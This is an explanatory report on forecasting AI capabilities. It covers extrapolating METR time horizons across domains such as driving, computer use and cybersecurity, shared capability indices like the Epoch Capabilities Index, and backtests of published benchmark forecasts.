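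Video length was a poor predictor of difficulty on the video test. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, although no video in the test is longer than an hour. To check whether most of the footage in long videos was irrelevant to the questions, METR ran a small model on another test, CG-Bench, which marks the segments needed to answer each question. Doubling the length of those segments lowered the score by about 0.9 percentage points, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. METR suspects that a question about a long video requires about as many steps as one about a short video.

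A job's price also didn't work as a substitute for the time it takes. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones. METR found this surprising because the jobs resemble its own tasks, and it still had no explanation in January 2026.

### Driving

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, is the clearest exception to the common growth rate. Its horizon doubled about every 20 months, or 0.6 times a year. METR estimated the horizon from owners' reports of how far the car went between disengagements, the moments when the driver took over. It assumed a constant risk of disengagement per minute, as in Ord's first model, so a car that averages 100 minutes between disengagements has a 50% horizon of 100 × ln 2, or about 69 minutes.

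A forecaster who applied software's four-month doubling time to Tesla's system would predict a 512-fold gain in three years, compared with about 3.5-fold at Tesla's own rate.

The error is more serious because driving needs much higher reliability than 50%. A car with a constant failure rate needs a 50% horizon of almost 350 hours to have a 99.9% chance of finishing a half-hour trip without a disengagement. Starting from an assumed horizon of one hour, reaching that level takes 8.4 doublings, which is 14 years at Tesla's rate and less than three years at the rate for software.

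But Tesla is only one company, and METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead, though Waymo doesn't publish comparable data. Tesla owners may also switch the system on only where they expect it to work well, which would skew the figures. The figures do show that a forecaster can't assume a four-month doubling time just because the machine is an AI system. It's unclear whether the best self-driving systems improve as slowly.

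### Turning a gap into a lag

METR described computer use as about two years behind the other domains. The arithmetic is short. With a gap of 50 times and a doubling time of four months,

$$\log_2 50 \approx 5.6, \qquad 5.6 \times 4 \approx 23 \text{ months}$$

A 40-fold gap takes 21 months to cover and a 100-fold gap takes 27, so the uncertainty in the gap matters little. The doubling time matters more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for software over the whole period from 2019 to 2025, and at that pace a 50-fold gap takes three years to cover.

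The result also depends on which domain's doubling time goes into the formula. We can use software's past rate to calculate how long ago software was where computer use is now, but we need the future rate of computer use to estimate when it will reach software's present level. METR's "two years behind" applies to both periods only if the two domains grow equally fast.

The calculation also assumes that AI progress in computer use will follow the same path as in software, only later. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) argues that domains have no such strict order of difficulty, because software happens to meet four conditions that help AI agents and other domains meet them to differing extents. On this view, progress in office work might stall at an obstacle that programming tasks don't have.

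Still, the calculation gives a testable forecast. In March 2025 the horizon was about 100 minutes for software and about 2 minutes for computer use. If the computer-use horizon doubles every four months, it should reach 27 minutes in June 2026, 38 minutes in August and 100 minutes in February 2027.

### Computer use since March 2025

The reported figures support the starting point. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* reports a median human time of about 112 seconds on OSWorld and a best AI score of a little over 40%. METR's correction for human failures raises the median to 155 seconds. With a slope of 0.6, the AI score then corresponds to a horizon of just under two minutes.

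By June 2026 this test had little room left to show improvement. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a revised version, OSWorld-Verified, while people had scored 72% on the original. XLANG Lab and collaborators therefore released a harder test, described in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). It has 108 tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, bank records and emails, some of which arrive while the agent is working. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as in the original. Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6% of the tasks.

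The model's score fell from 83.5% to 20.6% because the tasks changed. Both scores convert to nearly the same horizon, so the fall doesn't refute the forecast. The table treats every task as having the test's median length and assumes a slope of 0.6, so its horizons are approximate.

| Model and date | Test | Tasks completed | Estimated horizon | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | 83.5% | 17 min | 27 min |
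| Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026 | OSWorld 2.0 | 20.6% | 20 min | 27 min |
| Claude Fable 5, August 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | 86.0% | 21 min | 38 min |
| Muse Spark 1.3, August 2026 or later | OSWorld 2.0, August version | 32.0% | 40 min | 38 min or more |
| Claude Fable 5.1, August 2026 or later | OSWorld 2.0, altered tasks | 41.7% | 65 min | 38 min or more |

The score for Fable 5 comes from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which copies the official table. The last two scores come from Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2*, a collection of published scores. Meta and Anthropic reported those two themselves, and Anthropic changed both the tasks and the grading, so its 41.7% isn't comparable with the rest. Snorkel AI, which helped build the test, ran Claude Opus 5 independently and got 31.4%, close to Meta's figure for Muse Spark.

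The forecast was fairly accurate. The computer-use horizon grew from 2 minutes to between 17 and 20 minutes in 15 months, doubling every four and a half to five months, slightly slower than the assumed four. It also remained much shorter than the software horizon. METR's software figure of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 is 36 times the 20 minutes estimated for its successor, Opus 4.8, on computer use. METR published no software horizon for Opus 4.8, and the gap would be larger if that horizon was longer than Opus 4.6's. Computer-use horizons kept growing at about the same pace as software horizons without catching up, as METR's two-year lag implies.

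How much to trust this depends on the slope. With a slope of 0.4, Opus 4.8 has an estimated horizon of 43 minutes on the short tasks and 9 minutes on the long ones. With a slope of 1, the estimates are 8 and 38 minutes. The two estimates match at a slope of 0.57, which supports METR's assumption of 0.6. But METR warned about this sort of comparison, because two tests of one domain can differ in many ways besides length.

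Results within OSWorld 2.0 fit the assumed curve less well. If we fit the curve to Claude Opus 4.7's overall score, it should complete at least 30% of half-hour tasks. On tasks under 45 minutes, it and GPT-5.5 completed only 20 to 24%. At the other end, the curve predicts about 10% on three-hour tasks, and neither model completed any task longer than 163 minutes. (This is weaker evidence than it looks. If there were 20 such tasks, a model with a 10% chance at each would fail them all about one time in eight.)

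The short tasks were hard for reasons unrelated to length. Judging from the published percentages, nine of the 108 tasks take people less than half an hour, and only one of those was easy for agents. In one booking task, a pop-up window moves around the screen. A person closes it, but an agent works from still screenshots and clicks where the window used to be. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that time-horizon trends from software transfer only partially to computer use. The growth rate could still be similar in both domains, because this conclusion is about which tasks agents can complete.

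The scoring method matters even more than the slope. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* explains that an agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint, while a partial score counts the share it passes. Opus 4.8's partial score was 54.8%. Using that score in METR's formula would give a horizon of two hours instead of 20 minutes, and would suggest that computer use had reached the 100-minute mark eight months early. METR's horizons count successes and failures, so completed tasks are the fairer comparison.

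### Hacking tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures horizons on cybersecurity tasks, in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. AISI defines the horizon as the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. With a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, so AISI's 16-minute figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 corresponds to roughly 80 minutes on METR's usual scale.

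AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. The first figure is from the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, and the second, measured from late 2024, is from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend.

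In this case, software's growth rate would have predicted progress in cybersecurity better than cybersecurity's own trend. AISI calculates that METR's 80% horizons for software doubled every 4.2 months from late 2024. In November 2025, cybersecurity's trend, a doubling every eight months, implied growth of about 70% over the next half year, while software's rate implied a factor of 2.7. The new models exceeded even the revised cybersecurity trend, a doubling every 4.7 months. But the two measures are closely related, because METR's suite already includes some cybersecurity tasks and the same models are tested on both.

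A separate series by Lyptus Research, with ten security professionals, gives a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours. For Opus 4.6, this is a quarter of METR's software figure. That gap is two doublings, which would put hacking about 11 months behind software. Part of the difference may come from the limit of two million tokens per task (tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes).

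AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens also lowers scores, and AISI chose it partly for that reason. Without it, models succeed so often that no horizon can be calculated. Even with it, Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks, with few attempts at those six, and estimated how long the others take. The doubling time before Mythos is fairly robust, since it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model is left out, but the horizons of the newest models are mostly unknown.

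### Software that is easy to check

Horizons also vary widely within software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* looks at programming jobs that a computer can easily check and that need few new ideas, such as writing a faster replacement for an existing program. It estimates that the 50% horizon on these jobs was between one month and several years as of 1 March 2026. That is about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, while the author had expected about four times. Multiplying METR's 12 hours for Opus 4.6 by 20 gives 240 hours, or six working weeks, which is near the bottom of the range.

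Redwood's explanation is that easy checking helps in two ways. Developers can train a model on easily checked tasks because a computer can score them, as with games and formal proofs. The agent can also write its own tests as it works and keep fixing whatever fails, so a bad decision wastes time but rarely ruins the result. Redwood thinks the second advantage is larger. If an agent can notice and repair all its mistakes, a longer job just takes more work, and each doubling of the horizon becomes easier than the previous one.

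The estimate is based on much less evidence than METR's. The Redwood author gave agents two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years, and judged that the agents did 3 to 12 months' worth of that work. Nobody timed people on the same projects. The author also spent an hour or two writing instructions and had to prompt the agents to keep going. On a research task limited by the need for good ideas, the agent made as much progress as a person would in a few days to a little over a week. Agents' time horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies seem to be two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks.

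If the factor of 20 is roughly right, two programming jobs can differ almost as much as software differed from computer use in METR's study. That would make "software" too broad a source domain. A forecaster who wants to apply METR's trend to accounting should first ask whether a computer could check the accounts as easily as it checks a program.

### Do bad human times spoil the trend?

With one researcher's practice times standing in for "humans" on several tests, the obvious worry is that the lengths are wrong. If all of them are wrong by the same factor, every horizon shifts by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. Trouble arises when the error grows with length. Suppose the longest tasks on a test really take half as long as METR thinks, the shortest are right, and the error changes smoothly in between. Then

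$$\text{true doubling time} = \frac{\text{measured doubling time}}{1-\dfrac{\log 2}{\log r}}$$

where r is the ratio of the longest task to the shortest. METR defends its own software trend by pointing out that its tasks cover a range of about 10,000. With that r, the true doubling time is only 8% longer than the measured one.

The same defense doesn't work for the other tests. METR's assumed lengths for LiveCodeBench run from 4 to 80 minutes, so r is 20 and the same mistake means the true doubling time is 30% longer than estimated. That error is small enough to leave the range of two to six months for the whole group usable, but too large to support a ranking of the domains within it.

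METR also acknowledges that most of its longer tasks have estimated times instead of measured ones, so a consistent error in the estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in software results in 2025.

### Which domains get a test at all?

METR suspects that its sample is biased toward fast progress. People tend to build tests for skills they expect AI to acquire soon, and METR says its own tasks are mostly ones that models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years. Tests also have to be cheap to run and score, which makes it easy for developers to train on similar tasks.

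With a slope of 0.6, a model's score on tasks of one length rises from 10% to 90% over 7.3 doublings of its horizon. If the horizon doubles every four months, that rise takes about two and a half years, and the test shows a clear trend. At Tesla's doubling time of 20 months, it takes 12 years, and most researchers would have abandoned the test long before then. A survey of popular tests will therefore contain mostly domains where progress is fast, even if slow ones are common.

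METR's study had few domains with short horizons, so it couldn't show whether such domains usually catch up or stagnate. The later OSWorld results are encouraging, but they come from one domain that AI companies were working hard on. METR notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these tests mostly leave out. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, horizons across all economically valuable tasks probably range over several orders of magnitude.

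### Are all doublings equal?

A lag calculation counts doublings, so it assumes that each doubling represents about the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's results for 228 software tasks and 26 models. METR assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They allowed the relationship to curve, in the same way for every model, and found that difficulty for AI barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

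Nguyen and Fithian checked the new curves on groups of tasks left out of the fit. The curves beat a version of METR's method on all 12 measures, with the gains mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual models the improvement was too small to separate from noise, and the overall trend remained. They also calculated an ability score for each model that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into minutes. After rescaling, it followed METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² of 0.996). So METR's chart seems to show steady progress in something, but minutes may be a misleading label for it.

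This affects the forecast for computer use, because 3.9 of the 5.6 doublings between 2 and 100 minutes fall between 2 and 30 minutes. If the line for computer use is also flat in that range, the tenfold gain from March 2025 to June 2026 was the easier part, and AI will reach 100 minutes later than February 2027. Nobody has fitted such a line for computer use. The poor results on OSWorld 2.0's shorter tasks are about what a flat stretch would produce, but there are too few of those tasks to tell.

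Even within software, a task's length leaves much of its difficulty unexplained. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across models. When a model attempted one task several times, all the attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, while METR's curve would predict about 60% if attempts were independent. A horizon averages over tasks a model can do and tasks it can't, and a new domain may contain a very different mixture. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that human time may not be the best measure of difficulty for robotics.

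### The chess engine's horizon

In a footnote to its study, METR repeats Tamay Besiroglu's remark that chess engines plausibly have time horizons of years. Presumably he meant that a person might need years of analysis to match what an engine finds quickly. At the other extreme, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

If the chess engine's horizon is one working year, or 2,000 hours, it is 60,000 times as long as the one for coffee. That is about 16 doublings, so at four months each, coffee-making should follow chess by a little over five years. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, which would put coffee-making in about 2002, far too early. The calculation fails because chess engines and Claude share almost nothing except faster chips, so no common process was doubling both horizons. It worked much better for computer use, where the same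 models, with the same funding, were given both kinds of test.

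## Forecasts through a shared capability score

Today's AI models take dozens of the same tests, from mathematics contests to hacking exercises. A forecaster can pool these results into a shared capability score and use it to predict how models will do on another test. The forecaster estimates one score for each existing model, extends the best scores into the future, and converts the extended score into a result on the target test. Because this method draws on many domains instead of one, the forecaster doesn't have to argue that one domain resembles another, such as Go and chess. The method still assumes that whatever makes models better at most tests will also make them better at the target test.

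### From a release date to a test result

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of predicting a model's test results. Two predict a result directly from the model's release date or the computing power used to train it. The other four first use the date or computing power to estimate a capability score, then predict the result from that score.

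The forecasts use one of two capability scores. One is an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The other is the first principal component of a table of test scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test. This component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. If models that do well on one test mostly do well on the others, it accounts for most of the differences in the table.

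With x for the release date, z for the capability score and y for the test result, the method fits

$$z = cx + d, \qquad y = \sigma(ez + f)$$

where σ is the same S-curve as before. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the straight line only to frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten, because they wanted to forecast the best result available at a given date. They fitted the S-curve to all models, since weak models also help show how capability relates to the test result. This split is useful when a test is new. A dozen models may have taken it, which is too few for a trend over time, but the trend can come from the many models that have Elo ratings.

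The paper checks the six methods on 38 models that have results on six tests. It divides the models into four groups by release date, then predicts each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for frontier models, in percentage points.

| Capability score | Starting from computing power | Starting from release date |
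|---|---|---|
| None (direct prediction) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Going through a capability score improved forecasts that started from the release date, but forecasts from computing power through Elo were the least accurate of all. The measured errors are noisy because each group contained few frontier models. Some test periods lasted only two months, so the backtest provides little evidence about the error a year ahead. None of the six tests involved agents, which Pimpale and colleagues went on to forecast.

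Those forecasts used the release date and Elo, the second-best route, because nearly every leading model had an Elo rating, while companies had mostly stopped publishing how much computing power they used. Elo has a drawback for long forecasts because a rating only has meaning relative to the other models in the pool. A forecast of "1,400 in 2027" means a rating of 1,400 relative to the models of early 2025.

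### How the agent forecasts turned out

Pimpale and colleagues forecast January 2026 results on three tests. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects, Cybench has cybersecurity tasks, and RE-Bench has the AI research tasks on which human experts had beaten agents when both had 32 hours.

Results on such tests depend heavily on elicitation, the effort people put into improving a model's performance with better instructions, tools and repeated attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple setup that Pimpale and colleagues used, and 62.2% in the best public setup. They therefore made separate forecasts for low elicitation and for the best systems. The low-elicitation forecasts used their own runs of 17 models, and the others added published leaderboard results.

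| Test and setup | Forecast | Published result | Score for the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, best systems | 87% | 74.5% by mid-2025, still under 88% at the end of the year | Probably too high, by less than 13 points |
| SWE-bench Verified, little elicitation | 54% | None in the same setup | Open |
| Cybench, best systems | 66% | 82% | 16 points too low |
| Cybench, little elicitation | 55% | None in the same setup | Open |
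| RE-Bench, little elicitation | 0.73 | Most of the way to the best human score | Too low, though for a better setup than the forecast assumed |

The Cybench result comes from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Elicitation probably explains part of the miss, since Pimpale and colleagues had noted that developers had so far put little effort into Cybench. They also forecast that the best systems would reach 90% around December 2026. An S-curve through 66% in January and 90% in December passes 82% in about July 2026, so AI reached 82% roughly half a year earlier than forecast.

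AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* calls progress on SWE-bench Verified surprisingly slow. The project's own scenario had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, over ten points above the best score achieved. But OpenAI audited 138 of the test's 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of those, or 82 problems, had checks that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. An agent that solved every problem correctly but failed all of those checks would score about 84%, less than the forecast. Agents can still pass a faulty check by luck or because they have seen the expected solution, and OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The S-curve behind the 87% relied on the assumption that a perfect agent scores 100%. So this forecast may have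 missed because of the test and not because AI progressed more slowly than expected.

The RE-Bench forecast is harder to check because the published figures are rough. A score of 1 matches an expert baseline, and Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to reach it around December 2026. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that by the spring of 2025, METR had found that OpenAI's o4-mini, given a total of 32 hours, did better than the median human expert across five tasks. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) warns that its figure for o4-mini covers only five of the seven tasks and was read off a graph. The 95% interval for reaching a score of 1 ran from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval of nearly eight years is reasonable given that METR had shared scores for only eight models, but it is of little use for planning.

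AI Digest had also asked people for their forecasts. The median forecasts for the end of 2025 were 88% on SWE-bench Verified and 62% on Cybench. Each was within four points of the formula's forecast and missed the actual score in the same direction. On RE-Bench, people expected AI to close most of the gap to the best human performance, which Epoch AI judged "basically right". The formula was slightly more accurate than the survey on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, but less accurate on RE-Bench.

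Pimpale and colleagues had expected that if their forecasts were wrong, they would be too low. They fitted nearly everything to models that improved through more training, just as developers were starting to build reasoning models, which improve by computing for longer before they answer. The results on Cybench and RE-Bench are consistent with this expectation.

### The Rosetta Stone formula at work

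Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like. Ho and colleagues instead estimate capability from the test results themselves, with the formula introduced earlier:

$$\text{score} = \sigma(\alpha(C-D))$$

Ho and colleagues jointly estimated the capability C of 179 models and the difficulty D and slope α of 38 tests from 1,324 results. A full table would have 6,802 entries, so more than four-fifths are missing. The method still works because different models were run on overlapping sets of tests. If GPT-4 was run on an old test that GPT-3 was also run on, and a new one that GPT-5 was also run on, its two results link GPT-3 to GPT-5 even though those two share no test. To have enough of these links, Ho and colleagues kept only models with results on at least four tests.

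The formula depends only on the difference between C and D, so adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty does not change its result. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

Epoch AI publishes an updated version of this score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combined 41 tests (Epoch AI, *Overview*). The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other model gets an average and a 90% interval relative to these two (Epoch AI, *Methodology*). The rise of 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues found equals 13 or 16 ECI points a year, depending on which of the two 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the reference.

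Suppose the best model has an index of 140 and the frontier rises by 14 points a year. What will the best model score a year from now on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems, and on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles? Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. At an index of 154,

$$\text{WeirdML: } \sigma(0.08 \times 8.6) = 67\%, \qquad \text{ARC-AGI: } \sigma(0.21 \times 8.6) = 86\%$$

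At a capability score of 140, the model is expected to score 39% on WeirdML and about 25% on ARC-AGI. As its capability score rises, its expected ARC-AGI score overtakes its WeirdML score. A forecaster who applied the WeirdML gain of 28 percentage points to ARC-AGI would predict 53%, which is about 33 percentage points too low.

Forecasters have to estimate a new test's difficulty and slope from early results, which are often low. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists GPT-5 nano with an index of 138.8 and 8% on FrontierMath, and GPT-5 mini with 142.0 and 19%. An S-curve through these two points has a slope of 0.315 and predicts that GPT-5, at 150, will score 75%. By the end of 2025, months after GPT-5 came out, the best result of any model was 40.7%. Near the bottom of the curve, a few lucky or unlucky answers can change the slope enough to ruin the forecast. More models would help, but only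 if some of them score well above zero. Ho and colleagues mention that most of their Cybench results were low, which may be another reason Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for that test was inaccurate.

### Results the formula had not seen

Ho and colleagues tested their formula by hiding a tenth of the results at a time and predicting them from the rest. It accounted for about 86% of the variation in scores, with a typical error of 10 percentage points. But they hid results at random, so the formula could use later models' results to predict those of earlier models. The test therefore measured how well the formula fills gaps in a table, which is easier than forecasting.

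They also ran a real backtest, extending the capability trend from the start of September 2024. The forecast for the following year was slightly too low. They chose that date as a hard case because it was just before reasoning models appeared, and every model that set a new capability record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. When they allowed the trend to change slope once, the best fit had it rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. Two years after such a change, a forecast still using the old rate would be about a year behind. However, the evidence for a change in pace is weaker than the doubling suggests, because the same procedure reported an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated records that had none.

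A more direct test of cross-domain extrapolation is to use the pooled score to predict a measure outside the pool. Ho and colleagues did this with METR's time horizons, fitting a line to about 60% of the models and checking it on the rest. The pooled score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. When they used single benchmarks instead, the median was 62% across the 18 with enough data. FrontierMath reached 97%, but with only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average horizon for every model, even though it and most of METR's tasks test software skills.

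That last result is surprising, and faults in the test may have contributed to it. It is still a good reason to distrust a source domain chosen because it looks similar to the target. Averaging over many tests reduces the effect of any one test's quirks, including faulty checks and answers that leaked into the training data.

Combining tests into a shared score would not correct for companies training their models for popular tests in general. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of such training by estimating capability twice, once from recent tests on which AI companies report results and once from recent tests on which they don't. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the tests companies report, equivalent to two to three months of progress. Random splits of the tests often gave differences nearly as large, so there may be no effect.

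### What one number leaves out

Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Yangjun Ruan and colleagues in which the first principal component explained about 80% of the variance in models' test results. A single score for general ability is therefore a good summary of the results from a group that includes both weak and strong models.

A shared capability score explains less of the difference among the best models than among all models, because the best models are closer in general ability. Suppose, for illustration, that general ability contributes 80 units of variance across all models and particular skills contribute 20. If the best models are spread only a quarter as widely in general ability, its variance falls to a sixteenth, or 5 units. If particular skills still contribute 20, general ability explains a fifth of the variance among the best models. In the data of Ho and colleagues,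 the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other on the capability score, while GPT-4 and GPT-5 were more than a unit apart. Forecasters can use the score to predict roughly when some model will reach a milestone, but it is unlikely to predict which company's model will get there first.

The remaining differences follow a pattern. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their capability scores predicted and worse on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken. Gemini models showed the reverse. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on nearly the same data and found that two components explained most of the variance. He called the second one "Claudiness", a profile of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Ho and colleagues take such differences as weak evidence that companies train their models for different purposes.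 If so, the pattern could change whenever a company changed its priorities, and forecasters shouldn't treat it as permanent.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a partial remedy: separate indices for fields such as software and mathematics. These keep each test's difficulty and slope but calculate a model's capability only from tests in that field. A software milestone can then be forecast from more closely related results, though each score is based on fewer tests. *ADeLe*, a set of questions described in *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, goes further by rating every question's difficulty on several dimensions, and these ratings don't depend on which models took the test.

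### Adding people to the scale

Most readers can't interpret a capability score of 2.65, so researchers have tried to mark human levels on the scale. The best-known result, from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* (2026), is a forecast that AI will reach the level of top human performers in October 2027.

The lab collected published human results on the same tests and sorted them into groups. It treated each group as another AI model and used the formula to estimate capabilities for the groups along with the real models. It then drew a straight line through the capabilities of the three best AI models at each date and noted when the line passed each group's capability.

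| Group | Capability | Date when AI reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist, such as a PhD student from another field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 |

By these figures, AI would pass through the human range in just under five years. That happens to match the earlier rough estimate from GPQA scores.

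The first three dates are in the past. The last depends on the top-performer level, which is based on only two results: a top player's 90% on GeoBench, and a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalist's 90% on the hardest part of MATH, a set of contest problems. GeoBench is also one of the tests that the formula predicts worst. The lab gives a 95% interval of May 2027 to March 2028 but says the interval leaves out the uncertainty about the top-performer level.

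The uncertainty in the human level is large. On a test with a slope of 1, a score of 90% puts a person 2.2 units above the test's difficulty, and a score of 95% puts them 2.9 units above it. AI gains about 0.8 units a year in the lab's figures, so five more percentage points for the two champions would move the date by about 11 months, which is longer than the whole published interval. It would be fairer to say that the trend reaches a poorly measured human level sometime in the later 2020s.

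The lab also removed eight of the original 38 tests, including ARC-AGI and WinoGrande, because people find them easy and AI models have found them hard. When it put them back, average humans ranked above domain experts. This happened because researchers mostly give common-sense tests to ordinary people, who did well where AI models struggled, and science tests to experts, who got hard questions wrong. A reader objected that AI clearly hadn't surpassed the average human, because average humans still have jobs. The lab replied that it was comparing results on closed technical questions, and that experts had scored lower on those.

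In late August 2026 the same group replaced the single scale with four. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) scores every model and human group on four abilities and lets each test weigh them differently. It predicted held-out results much better than a single scale did. Based on the tests that depend most on each ability, the group named them fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks), and legacy question answering. The group made no forecast for the last one because nobody had run those old tests on recent models.

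The single date of October 2027 then breaks up into several:

- In scientific knowledge and reasoning, AI has probably passed every human group already. The group attributes this to breadth of recall more than to skill at doing science. On one set of chemistry questions, experts scored 43% and the best model 81%.
- In agentic capabilities, AI was reaching the skilled generalist in the summer of 2026 and should pass a committee of experts by mid-2027.
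- In fluid intelligence, AI should reach the domain expert in spring 2027 and the top performer by mid-2028.

These dates are also uncertain. Only 6% of the possible results exist, and without extra assumptions the calculation gave different answers each time it was run. The researchers therefore assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that new versions of a model tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently, with AI still below the average human in fluid intelligence but about to pass every group in agentic capabilities.

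### Is every point worth the same?

Epoch AI's *FAQ* claims that the index is linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Many people read the chart this way, but no capability scale is known to have equal units. Physicists can check that a degree Celsius is the same size anywhere on the scale only because they have a theory of temperature, and nobody has such a theory for capability.

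The spacing on the index depends on the choice of an S-curve to relate benchmark scores to capability. With a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% takes one unit of capability, and so does going from 73% to 88%. Ho and colleagues also tried a formula in which the score rises in a straight line from 0 to 100%. Under that formula, the first gain takes about 1.5 times as much capability as the second, because it is 23 points rather than 15. The two formulas fit the data almost equally well (R² of 0.864 and 0.868), so the data can't establish which score gains take equal amounts of capability.

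The tests may also distort the scale. People write new tests to distinguish between current models, and many tests since 2024 involve mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are especially good at. Some of the acceleration in 2024 could therefore come from a change in what the tests measure.

A forecaster can reply that predicting a test result doesn't require equal units. Take any function g that always increases, and replace every capability C by C′ = g(C). The formula becomes

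$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(g^{-1}(C')-D)\big)$$

which predicts exactly the same results as before. Stretching the scale in one place and squeezing it in another makes no difference, as long as the forecaster adjusts the curve to match. Someone who claims that AI progress has doubled in speed needs equal units. Someone who claims that a model with an index of 154 will score 86% on ARC-AGI does not.

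The reply is right about converting capability into a test result, but it doesn't fully cover the earlier step of extending the trend in time, which still depends on the scale. Suppose the best model's capability, C, rises from 2.10 to 2.65 in a year. A straight line gives 3.20 after one more year and 4.30 after three. If capability is instead measured as C′ = e<sup>C</sup>, the two starting values become 8.2 and 14.2. Extending those in a straight line and converting back to C gives 3.00 after one year and 3.47 after three. The forecasts differ by 0.2 units after one year and by 0.83 after three, which is a year and a half of progress at 0.55 units a year.

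Forecasters can choose between such scales by checking which gave a straighter line in the past and smaller errors in backtests, even if they don't know which has equal units. Two years of data from a handful of frontier models may be too little to show which scale is better. The choice hardly matters for a one-year forecast, because the error on a single test is often larger than the difference between the scales' forecasts.

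## From software tests to automated research and other work

Most of the forecasts so far predicted results on another test, so a published score could show whether they were right. Forecasts of automated AI research also start from test results, but they predict when AI will be able to do a job. The best known is AI 2027, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025. In it, a fictional company automates its coding in March 2027 and its research by August, and by December it has an AI system that far surpasses people at every cognitive task.

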